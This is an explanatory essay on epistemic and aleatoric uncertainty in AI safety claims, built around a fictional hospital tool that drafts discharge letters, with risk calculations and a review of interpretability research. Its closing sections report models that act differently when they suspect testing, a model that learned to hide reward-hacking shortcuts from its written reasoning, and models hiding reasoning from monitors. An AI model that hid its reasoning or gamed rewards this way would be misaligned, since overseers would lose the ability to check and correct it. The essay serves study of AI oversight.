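# Epistemic uncertainty about AI systems: what is not known about how they are built, what they output and what they affect

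## What is being claimed when an AI system is called safe?

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge rather than from chance. With AI systems, the missing knowledge concerns how a system came to work as it does, what it will output when people use it, and how those outputs will affect people and the natural environment. The person who lacks this knowledge may be the engineer who trained the system, the hospital manager who bought it or the official who has to rule on it. The confidence a model assigns to its own predictions is a separate matter. The gaps become pressing when somebody calls a system safe, because that is a claim about how likely harm is, and nobody can support it without knowing a good deal about the system and the place where it will run.

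### From training data to a working system

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how training produces them. A developer first collects and cleans a very large body of examples, called the training data. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and the network gradually learns general patterns and a broad range of information. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples from a particular field, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising the rest.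 Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

A fair test needs examples that the model has not already learned from. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, therefore defines training data and testing data separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit the model, and testing data are used to check its performance independently before it goes on the market. Even a fair test has limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real settings. Some common tests are out of date, some cover a narrow set of tasks, and some contain questions that were already in the training data.

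The trained network is also only one part of what people use. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Other systems add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, or software that lets the model plan and use tools. A company can build a system without training a model by renting access to another developer's model through an application programming interface (API), a channel for sending inputs and receiving outputs. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights to itself.

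### The chain from developer to patient

Several organisations may therefore be involved between the training of a model and its output affecting someone. Under the AI Act, a "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "downstream provider" builds a model, often another company's, into a system. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. In plainer words, these are the model's developer, the vendor of the finished tool and the organisation that uses it.

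A fictional hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year buys a tool from a medical software vendor. When a patient is about to go home, the tool gathers the notes from the electronic record, adds the vendor's instructions and sends everything to another company's closed language model. The model returns a draft discharge summary, the letter in which the hospital tells the patient's family doctor what was wrong, what it did and what should happen next. A hospital doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft. The family doctor then acts on it, and the patient may never learn that software wrote the first version.

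A university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, has an arrangement much like this one. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a tool used there. The tool is made by Epic Systems, which supplies the hospital's record software, and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. Epic chose the model and does not disclose the exact wording of the instructions, and the hospital's researchers could not substitute another model. Clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries, one by a physician and one by the tool, without knowing which was which. Both sets had the same median total, 14 points out of 15, but the tool's summaries were shorter and less complete. Twenty of them (6.8%) scored two or less out of five for completeness, and ten of those left out the clinical course. The raters found no invented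 content, but they did not have the full patient record to check the summaries against.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers already have terms for such cases. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm.

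In the fictional hospital, the hazard is a drafting tool that can get a letter wrong. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a paper on checking clinical summaries, calls the two kinds of error omission, where the draft leaves out something vital, and commission, where it contradicts the record or makes something up. Suppose the hospital has halved a patient's dose of a blood thinner and the draft omits the change. This omission is the hazardous event. The harm is the bleeding that can follow if the hospital doctor misses the omission and the family doctor renews the old dose. Its severity can range from a large bruise to death, and its likelihood is how often the whole sequence occurs.

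Harm can also include more than physical injury. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, so a public office could do serious harm if its system turned down applicants because of their ethnic origin.

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the ISO/IEC guide has nearly the same definition. Neither prescribes a formula for combining the two. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, note that assessors typically weight the size of the consequences by their probability, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can be rated as equal risks.

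A test score is a different kind of quantity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that measures of what a model can do are inputs to a risk estimate and cannot stand in for one. An estimate has to follow the path from hazard to harm and attach a likelihood and a severity to it. For the blood-thinner case, the likelihood part might look like this, with invented figures:

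chance of injury per discharge = chance that the draft omits an important change of medicine (2%) × chance that the hospital doctor misses the omission (10%) × chance that nobody catches it later (20%) × chance that the patient then comes to harm (5%)

Each figure assumes that the steps before it have already happened. Their product is 0.00002, or one injury in 50,000 discharges. At 20,000 discharges a year, the hospital should expect about two such injuries every five years. If the doctors get used to good drafts, read them faster and miss half of the omissions instead of a tenth, the expected number rises to two injuries a year, although the model has not changed. A figure for the model alone could not have shown this increase, because the likelihood of harm depends on the tool, the staff and the patients together.

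### What the word "safe" adds

The ISO/IEC guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, according to the current values of society. It warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and it advises writers of standards to avoid the adjective where it conveys nothing useful, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

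A safety claim states that a system's risk in a stated use is acceptably low. For a tool that drafts doctors' letters, the factual part of the claim is that the risk is at or below some level. The evaluative part is that this level is acceptable, perhaps because letters that doctors write unaided also contain errors. Missing knowledge undermines the factual part first. Engineers call a structured argument for a safety claim, together with its evidence, a safety case.

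The stated use matters because evidence from one use may not apply to another. The AI Act ties a system's "intended purpose" to the specific context and conditions that the provider names. In Groningen, Mehri and colleagues tested unedited drafts to judge the tool on its own. In routine use there, physicians must review and edit each draft. Editing could remove errors that the researchers counted. But working from a draft could also make a tired physician less careful, and they might sign a letter that is missing a paragraph. The study was not designed to show which happens, and the researchers are examining the edited drafts separately.

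A safety claim also needs to state the period it covers. The Royal Society's 1983 definition, which Zanotti and colleagues cite as the classic one, equates risk with the probability of an adverse event "during a stated period of time" or as the result of a particular challenge. In the invented example, if one discharge in 50,000 leads to an injury and the discharges are independent, the chance of at least one injury in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^20,000, or about 33%. Over five years it is about 86%, so the same tool is unlikely to injure anyone in one year but likely to do so within five. The period also matters because the product can change. If the vendor switches to a new model in March, the figure from February describes a product that the hospital no longer has.

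Public statements that an AI system is safe seldom specify fully what is being claimed. Stanford University (2026) announced that a pilot of a discharge-summary tool at its own hospital had shown that "the AI-generated summaries were safe". According to the medical information service epocrates, this claim is based on physicians' detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm, one was likely to cause moderate harm, and none was likely to cause severe harm or death. This is encouraging evidence about the drafts, but it consists of judgements about the harm a summary might cause, not a count of what happened to patients, and it doesn't give the probability of harm over a year of use.

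Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose tool drafts clinical summaries, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The Texas attorney general alleged in 2024 that this and similar figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing and accepted a settlement that carried no financial penalty but requires it to describe its tools' performance more clearly.

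Even if the number was right, it allows for as many as 54 severe hallucinations in the more than 5.4 million summaries the company had generated by then, assuming the rate is per summary. At that rate, there would be one at the fictional hospital about every five years. A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions, the fault that marked the weakest letters in Groningen, or show whether anyone was harmed.

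### What an estimate would need, and who has it

Zanotti and colleagues use a scheme from disaster planning to set out what an assessor has to know. For an earthquake, the assessor asks how strong a shock is likely, who and what is in the zone, and how well the buildings would hold up. For an AI system, the assessor asks what could go wrong and how likely it is, who is exposed, and what makes those people more or less vulnerable.

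The question of what could go wrong in the hospital has two parts. The first is how the developer and the vendor made the system, which suggests where to look for errors. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that general-purpose systems tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. The vendor's design matters as much. In Groningen, laboratory results and scans reached the model only if a clinician had mentioned them in the notes, so the tool could not report a result that nobody had written about. The second part is how the system behaves on the inputs it will receive, in this case the hospital's own notes, which use local abbreviations and can cover forty-day stays.

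Exposure can mostly be measured by counting patients and wards. The harm an error would do to those patients varies far more. A poor letter could kill a woman of 85 who lives alone and takes eleven medicines, but it probably wouldn't kill a young man with a broken wrist.

In the fictional case, the three organisations hold this knowledge in pieces:

| What an estimate needs | Model developer | Vendor | Hospital |
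|---|---|---|---|
| How the system came about | Training data, post-training methods, its own test results | Its instructions and filters; about the model, only what the developer discloses | Sales material and instructions for use |
| How the system behaves on this hospital's notes | General test results, few of them on hospital notes | Tests on other customers' notes, and error reports | The notes themselves, and every draft since installation |
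| Who is exposed | Almost nothing | The number of letters | Patients by ward, age and diagnosis |
| How badly an error would hurt them | Almost nothing | Complaints that customers pass on | Medical records up to discharge, and readmissions |

None of these columns covers the family doctor, who may be the first to see an injury but cannot tell whether the mistake began with the software or with a colleague. The information in the developer's column is also not enough to understand the model. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training fits that logic to data.

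Some of the divisions exist for good reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to withhold details to protect trade secrets, even though this makes independent study harder. Privacy can also keep information from the companies. The Groningen hospital shared no identifiable patient data with Epic or OpenAI and had disabled outside review of the model's inputs and outputs. Patients would want this, but it prevented the companies best placed to correct the model from seeing how it handled patients' notes.

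## How does epistemic uncertainty differ from aleatoric uncertainty?

Epistemic uncertainty about the hospital's tool is the part that more information could in principle reduce, such as when people share what they know or run more tests. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance variation and remains even for someone who knows everything relevant in the chosen description. An assessor who had every record that the developer, the vendor and the hospital hold still could not say which of next year's patients a bad discharge letter would injure.

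Suppose a gambler knows that a coin lands heads half the time. Studying earlier tosses will not help the gambler predict the next one. The gambler then draws another coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 80% of the time, the other half land heads 20% of the time, and the two kinds look alike. The chance of heads on the first toss is again 50%. But if this coin lands heads in eight of its first ten tosses, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that it is one of the heads-heavy coins, and the gambler should put the chance of heads on the next toss at almost 80%. Ten tosses have removed nearly all the epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric uncertainty remains, because a gambler who always bets on heads will still lose about one toss in five.

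Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an example of uncertainty that involves no chance. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about a coin toss, but they can resolve this by looking the word up in a dictionary.

### Where the distinction comes from

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" refer to two ideas of probability. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) takes the distinction from Ian Hacking's 1975 account of how people thought about probability between Blaise Pascal and Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the aleatoric sense, a probability is the stable frequency of an event, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads. In the epistemic sense, it is a person's degree of belief, which can also be about a fact, such as what a Swahili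 word means.

Engineers who assessed nuclear plants needed both senses, because serious accidents are too rare to estimate their frequency from past records alone. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick stated risks in a "probability of frequency" format, which Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues describe as the most general format in Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk. The analyst considers the possible frequencies of an event, such as a pump failure, and assigns a probability to each. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, argued in the journal *Science* in 1990 for a similar separation between the uncertainty inside a physical model and the uncertainty about its parameters and assumptions. By 1996, practice varied enough that Paté-Cornell's *Uncertainties in risk analysis* distinguished six levels of sophistication in how analysts treat uncertainty.

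Machine-learning researchers adopted the terms and narrowed their meaning. According to Gruber and colleagues, the knowledge that could reduce epistemic uncertainty had once included expert opinion, additional variables and the right kind of model. With the rise of large neural networks, researchers came to assume that the network was flexible enough to fit the truth, so only more training data was missing. In an influential 2017 paper, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and much of the later dispute is about that description.

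### Splitting uncertainty into two terms

Let Y be the outcome of a toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let θ be the thing the gambler does not know, here the coin's chance of heads. The variance of Y is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean, and it splits exactly into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|θ)] + Var(E[Y|θ])

The first term is the aleatoric part, which the gambler finds by working out how much the outcomes would still vary if θ had a particular value, then averaging the result over all the values θ might have. The second term, the epistemic part, measures how much the expected outcome varies across those values, and it is zero when the gambler knows θ.

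| Next toss of | Total variance | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The coin from the bag, before any toss | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| The coin from the bag, after eight heads in ten tosses | 0.16 | 0.16 | about 0.0001 |

Variance suits numbers. A classifier sorts its inputs into categories, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", which have no meaningful distance between them. Its designers therefore tend to use Shannon entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which is 0 bits when one category is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard split:

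H(Y) = H(Y|Θ) + I(Y,Θ)

Capital Θ is the unknown quantity, treated as a random variable. The conditional entropy H(Y|Θ) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that would remain after learning Θ. The mutual information I(Y,Θ) is the average amount by which learning Θ would reduce the uncertainty. For the coin from the bag, the total uncertainty of 1 bit is the sum of 0.72 bits of conditional entropy and 0.28 bits of mutual information.

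Nobody can list every plausible setting of a large network's weights, so engineers often train an ensemble, typically five to ten networks that start from different random weights, and compare their predictions. If ten networks all predict a 50% chance that a scan shows a tumour, the formula attributes the whole bit of uncertainty to chance. If five predict 0% and five predict 100%, the average is still 50%, but the formula attributes the whole bit to missing knowledge.

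The choice between variance and entropy depends on the loss assigned to a mistake. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available action. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a forecast, and the entropy if the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome.

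### A model's confidence and people's confidence in the model

In machine learning, these formulas usually describe a model's uncertainty about one of its predictions. A safety assessor is uncertain about the model itself, and a good estimate of either uncertainty can leave the other unknown.

Suppose the vendor of the discharge tool adds a score to each draft, giving the probability that the draft is complete. The score is well calibrated if about 95% of the drafts that score 95% are complete. Calibration is useful, but it is an average over the cases that somebody checked. For example, five-sixths of the letters might come from wards where 99% of drafts are complete, and the rest from a geriatric ward where only 75% are. The average is 95%, so a tool that printed "95%" on every draft would pass the check while misleading the staff of every ward. If the vendor checked the score at other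 hospitals, even the average may not hold at this one.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that a predictor can lack the one fact that would settle a question, answer 50% every time, and still pass every calibration check, because 50% is the correct frequency for anyone without that fact. Recalibrating the predictor cannot supply the missing fact. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's stated uncertainty does not reliably show whether people can trust it, and that people must check its predictions against an outside source of truth.

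People's uncertainty about a model has both an aleatoric and an epistemic part. A hospital manager who knows the model's error rate still cannot say which patients will get a bad draft, and this uncertainty is aleatoric. The manager may also have epistemic uncertainty about the error rate itself.

### Two systems with the same risk per use

Two hypothetical systems do the same job. System A has a known 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use, independently of every other use. System B has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail 1 time in 100, and without the flaw it never fails. B's chance of failing on a single use is therefore 10% × 1%, which is also 1 in 1,000.

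Over 1,000 uses, the chance that A fails at least once is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. For B it is about 10%, because B will almost certainly fail at some point if it is flawed and cannot fail if it is sound. But a flawed B fails about ten times, so the expected number of failures is the same for both systems, at one each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on the next use | 0.1% | 0.1% |
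| Expected failures in 1,000 uses | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses | 63% | 10% |
| Variance of the number of failures: aleatoric term | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance of the number of failures: epistemic term | 0 | 9.0 |
| Chance of failure on the next use after 500 clean tests | 0.1% | 0.0007% |

The epistemic term is easy to overlook if one examines uses one at a time, because it makes up less than 1% of the variance for a single use of System B. The aleatoric term grows in proportion to the number of uses, but the epistemic term grows with the square of that number because the same unknown flaw affects every use. At 1,000 uses, the epistemic term accounts for about 90% of the variance.

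In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) regard this kind of dependence as a main reason for keeping the two uncertainties apart. After A fails, the next use is as risky as before, but a failure of B shows the user that the flaw is there, so the chance of failure on the next use rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. B's failures are also linked across sites. If 100 hospitals each use A 1,000 times a year, they will have roughly 100 failures between them, spread fairly evenly. If they all install copies of B, there is a 90% chance that none of them has any failures and a 10% chance that they have about 1,000 in total. Many organisations install copies of the same AI model, so an assessor who treats their failures as independent could badly underestimate the number of failures in the worst year.

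Testing also affects the two systems differently. A flawed B would get through 500 tests without a failure only 0.66% of the time (0.99^500). A sound B always would. By Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how well it predicted the result, the chance that B is flawed after 500 clean tests is

(0.10 × 0.0066) ÷ (0.10 × 0.0066 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07%

System A has about a 61% chance of passing 500 tests without a failure. Passing them gives no new information about its failure rate, which was already known to be 1 in 1,000.

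The example is simpler than any real case. The 10% is given, but for some hazards nobody can defend any such figure. In the example, a sound B also never fails, whereas tests without failures can only put an upper bound on a real system's failure rate.

### Does the line between them hold?

In these examples, the two kinds of uncertainty are clearly separated because the description fixes in advance what counts as chance. In other cases, the analyst has to choose a description. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a die roll, which is usually treated as pure chance. Someone who could measure the die's starting position and every rotation could predict the number, and all the uncertainty of a person without those measurements would then count as missing knowledge. In the hospital, which patients bleed after an unnecessarily high dose of a blood thinner may look like chance until somebody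 adds their kidney function to the data.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen build this choice into their definitions. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if the modeller does not.

An analyst's choice of model can change how much uncertainty counts as epistemic, which can affect decisions. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US expert panel reviewed guidance on analysing earthquake hazards. For a site in the eastern United States, an analyst can treat earthquakes as random events across a region or model individual faults, each with an unknown position, orientation and state of stress. Because little is known about those faults, the average hazard and total uncertainty are about the same either way, but the epistemic share is much larger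 in the fault model. A decision rule based on that share could therefore give different results for the same site. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic. The distinction can still be useful, but assessors need to state which model they used to make it.

Some machine learning researchers have recently argued that the pair of terms is inconsistent or incomplete. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show that they can disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is in a single example. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin has either two heads or two tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of possibilities left, since there are only two.

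Wimmer and colleagues make a related complaint about mutual information. The coin from the bag, which the gambler has narrowed down to two kinds, scores 0.28 bits. A coin about which the gambler knows nothing, so that every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, also scores 0.28 bits. The coin with two identical faces scores 1 bit. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance. That seems right, although a gambler who only wants to predict the next toss may care more about the conflict.

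The two estimates are also hard to separate in practice. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing amounts of data, they expected the aleatoric estimate to approach its true value from below. In three of four cases it started high and fell, so some of the uncertainty counted as aleatoric was epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Bálint Mucsányi and others in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates for the same inputs had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. With correlations this high, an engineer can hardly use the estimates to determine which kind of uncertainty a given input has.

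Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the confusion to using two words for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and these can differ. They propose asking instead how much new data would reduce uncertainty, and show that the answer depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting the data.

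Young proves this dependence on data collection with a construction in which a hidden fact determines the outcome in one region of cases, but all the training data come from another region, where the fact has no effect. More data from the same source never reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation from the region where the fact matters removes it. Suppose, for example, that the vendor has tested its tool only on neurology notes, where "MS" means multiple sclerosis, and the hospital's heart specialists use "MS" to mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. A million more neurology notes would not show how the tool reads the abbreviation in a heart patient's record, but a few cardiology notes would. If one new note in 10,000 came from cardiology, the vendor would need on the order of 10,000 new notes to learn much.

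Ensembles can miss this kind of ignorance. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of the problem. The true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the networks' measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training because they all converged on the same hedged answer.

The proof refutes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever vanishes with more training data, but not the older definition of it as uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Young expects that most practitioners, if asked, would fall back on something like the older definition, but complains that their software and validation routines still rely on the narrower one based on training data.

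### Language models that draw their words at random

A language model produces text by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same patient's notes can therefore give different drafts, and one may mention the halved dose of the blood thinner while the other leaves it out.

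*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the usual terms to the question the model has to answer. Uncertainty about the result of a fair coin toss is aleatoric, and uncertainty about a topic missing from the training data is epistemic. The model's random draw of words is another source of variation, and it is hard to classify as either. For the hospital doctor it is chance, since nothing in the notes shows which draft will appear. But an algorithm typically makes the draws, and its output follows from a starting number called the seed. Someone with the weights, the exact software and the seed could in principle reproduce the draft, so for that person the draw involves no chance. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat randomness during training this way, counting the seed as one more input to a deterministic procedure.

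It usually makes sense for a safety assessment to leave the seed out of the description, because the seed changes from run to run and nobody could use it to judge a draft without first producing the draft. It does matter whether a bad draft depends on the random draw or on the notes. Suppose one tool omits the dose change in 2% of draws, whichever patient it is writing about. A second tool has its random draws switched off and always takes the most probable fragment, so it gives the same draft every time for the same notes, and for 2% of patients that draft omits the change. If the hospital orders a second draft and compares the two, the chance that both omit the change falls to 0.04% with the first tool but stays at 2% with the second. With the second tool, however, testers might find out what the notes that lead to omissions have in common, perhaps their length, and the vendor could then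 fix the fault. Most real tools probably fail in both ways.

Even when an error comes from random sampling, people have to estimate its rate. If testers generate 1,000 drafts from one patient's notes and find 20 omissions, their best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be 1.5% or 2.5%. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* makes the same point about wind loads on buildings. The wind varies by chance, but engineers model that variation using past data, and their knowledge of it improves as they collect more.

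The distinction is also harder to draw in conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a user who asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. Even complete knowledge of cinema wouldn't give a single date from the question alone, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If the chatbot can ask which country the user means, the uncertainty becomes reducible, and whether it counts as epistemic depends on whether the chatbot will ask.

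### What a safety assessor can still use

For some decisions the distinction makes no difference. The National Academies panel points out that a rational gambler should bet the same way just before a coin is tossed, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and just after it lands under someone's hand, when the uncertainty is epistemic. Similarly, a hospital would have no reason to prefer System A or System B if it had to choose today, could never change its choice and cared only about the expected number of failures.

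Few hospitals are in that position. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, people can often refuse or delay a decision, or do something to reduce the uncertainty first. Testing System B before installing it makes sense, because 500 tests would have a more than 99% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists. With System A, the same tests would be wasted, and the money would be better spent on a second reader or another safeguard that catches failures when they happen.

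The panel also argues that the more an estimate could change during a project's life, the stronger the case for caution at the start, even when nobody can test in advance. An owner who builds to today's hazard estimate may have to strengthen the building at great expense if the estimate later rises above a legal limit, but gains only modestly if it falls. A hospital with System B runs a 10% risk of discovering, after it has retrained its staff and changed its routines, that the failure rate is ten times what it planned for.

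New information can therefore make a system look worse as well as better. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that new information may even increase uncertainty by revealing sources of it that nobody had recognised. It adds that finding these sources can be critical to a better decision.

When people disagree about whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric, they can use a check that PNNL, a US government laboratory, offers from its work on nuclear safety margins. The analyst moves the uncertain quantity from one category to the other and sees whether the conclusions change. If they do not, the disagreement does not need to be settled right away. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that the two terms remain useful for conveying a rough idea, provided that authors define them and say what they want to use them for.

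In a safety assessment, that means naming the information that would reduce an uncertainty and where it would have to come from. The calculation for System B assumed that any test could reveal the flaw. If the flaw affects only cardiology notes and all 500 tests used neurology notes, a clean result is equally likely with or without the flaw, so the chance that B is flawed is still 10%.

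## What do developers themselves not know about their systems?

The model's developer doesn't know why the discharge tool leaves out a halved dose, or how often the tool will do so next winter. If the developer sent the hospital the model's weights, training data, code and all its test results, the hospital would learn facts that developers usually withhold, but it still couldn't look up either answer.

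### Why there is no design to consult

The hospital's pharmacy probably also runs an ordinary program that warns when a prescription exceeds the maximum dose. A programmer wrote that rule. If the program misses an overdose, another programmer can find the line that compares the dose with the limit and see, for example, that somebody typed the limit in milligrams instead of micrograms.

People also write the code that trains a language model, but that code contains no rule about blood thinners. Whatever leads the model to mention a changed dose is spread across its weights, and the training process that set them leaves no record of what each weight is for.

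Anyone with a model's weights can print out every step of its calculation, so secrecy is not what prevents developers from explaining why it left something out of a letter. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word fragment, or about 100 trillion for a letter of 700 fragments. Checking one step per second would take a person about three million years, and would show that the arithmetic was correct without explaining the omission.

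The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this condition epistemic opacity in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), which is about simulations in science. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

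The definition refers to a particular person and time, so one tool can be opaque in several ways. The vendor's instructions to the model are opaque to the hospital, but the vendor could disclose them in a single email. The network's path from notes to letter is at present opaque to everyone. Whether it is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, no human will ever know enough. But an assessor might be satisfied with a much shorter account, such as that the model copies doses from the latest medication list and leaves out changes a doctor typed elsewhere. Researchers could conceivably find such an account.

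### What interpretability research can show

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs by examining its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They trained a second network that was easier to interpret to imitate parts of the original, identified units in it that respond to recognisable concepts, and traced how those units influenced one another. They found activity representing Texas as an intermediate step between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

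The replacement is the important step because activity that appears whenever Texas comes up could be a by-product with no influence on the answer. If changing the activity changes the answer in the predicted way, the activity is part of what causes the answer.

The same research shows that a model's description of its own workings can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

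These results cover much less than a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each tracing covered a single prompt, and the imitation network left some of the original's computation unexplained. In the same year, a Google DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into concepts, on detecting harmful intent in users' messages. On unfamiliar data, they did worse than a much simpler statistical classifier using the same activity, and the team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

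By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability tools to assess new models before release. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the tools found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, though it had not written this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that these signs were most common in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those about resisting shutdown. The tools therefore gave Anthropic information it could not have got from reading the model's text.

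Developers can find it hard to determine how much a model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice by the model. In 43% of transcripts, the score was at least 6, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the suspicion's effect on behaviour. The 43% figure does not show how the model acts when it suspects nothing.

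Interpretability can show that a particular state is present in a particular transcript and, with an intervention, that it affects the output there. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the tools may have no unit for the relevant concept, or the model may reach the same output by another route. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, states in its December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended.

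### Google's misplaced penalty

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, because it is far easier to follow than the network's internal activity, but it can easily become unreliable.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally trained the model, in part, to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning. Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. During one training run, Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which on its own would have looked like a success, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

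Google's staff had the weights, the data and the training code, but could not tell from these what the penalty had done. They had to compare what the model did with what it wrote. A developer that counted only the mentions would have drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate figures, and could have passed it on in good faith to every vendor and hospital downstream. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

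Even a developer that avoids this mistake may learn less from the reasoning of newer models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down steps. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models omit things in ordinary use without being told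 to.

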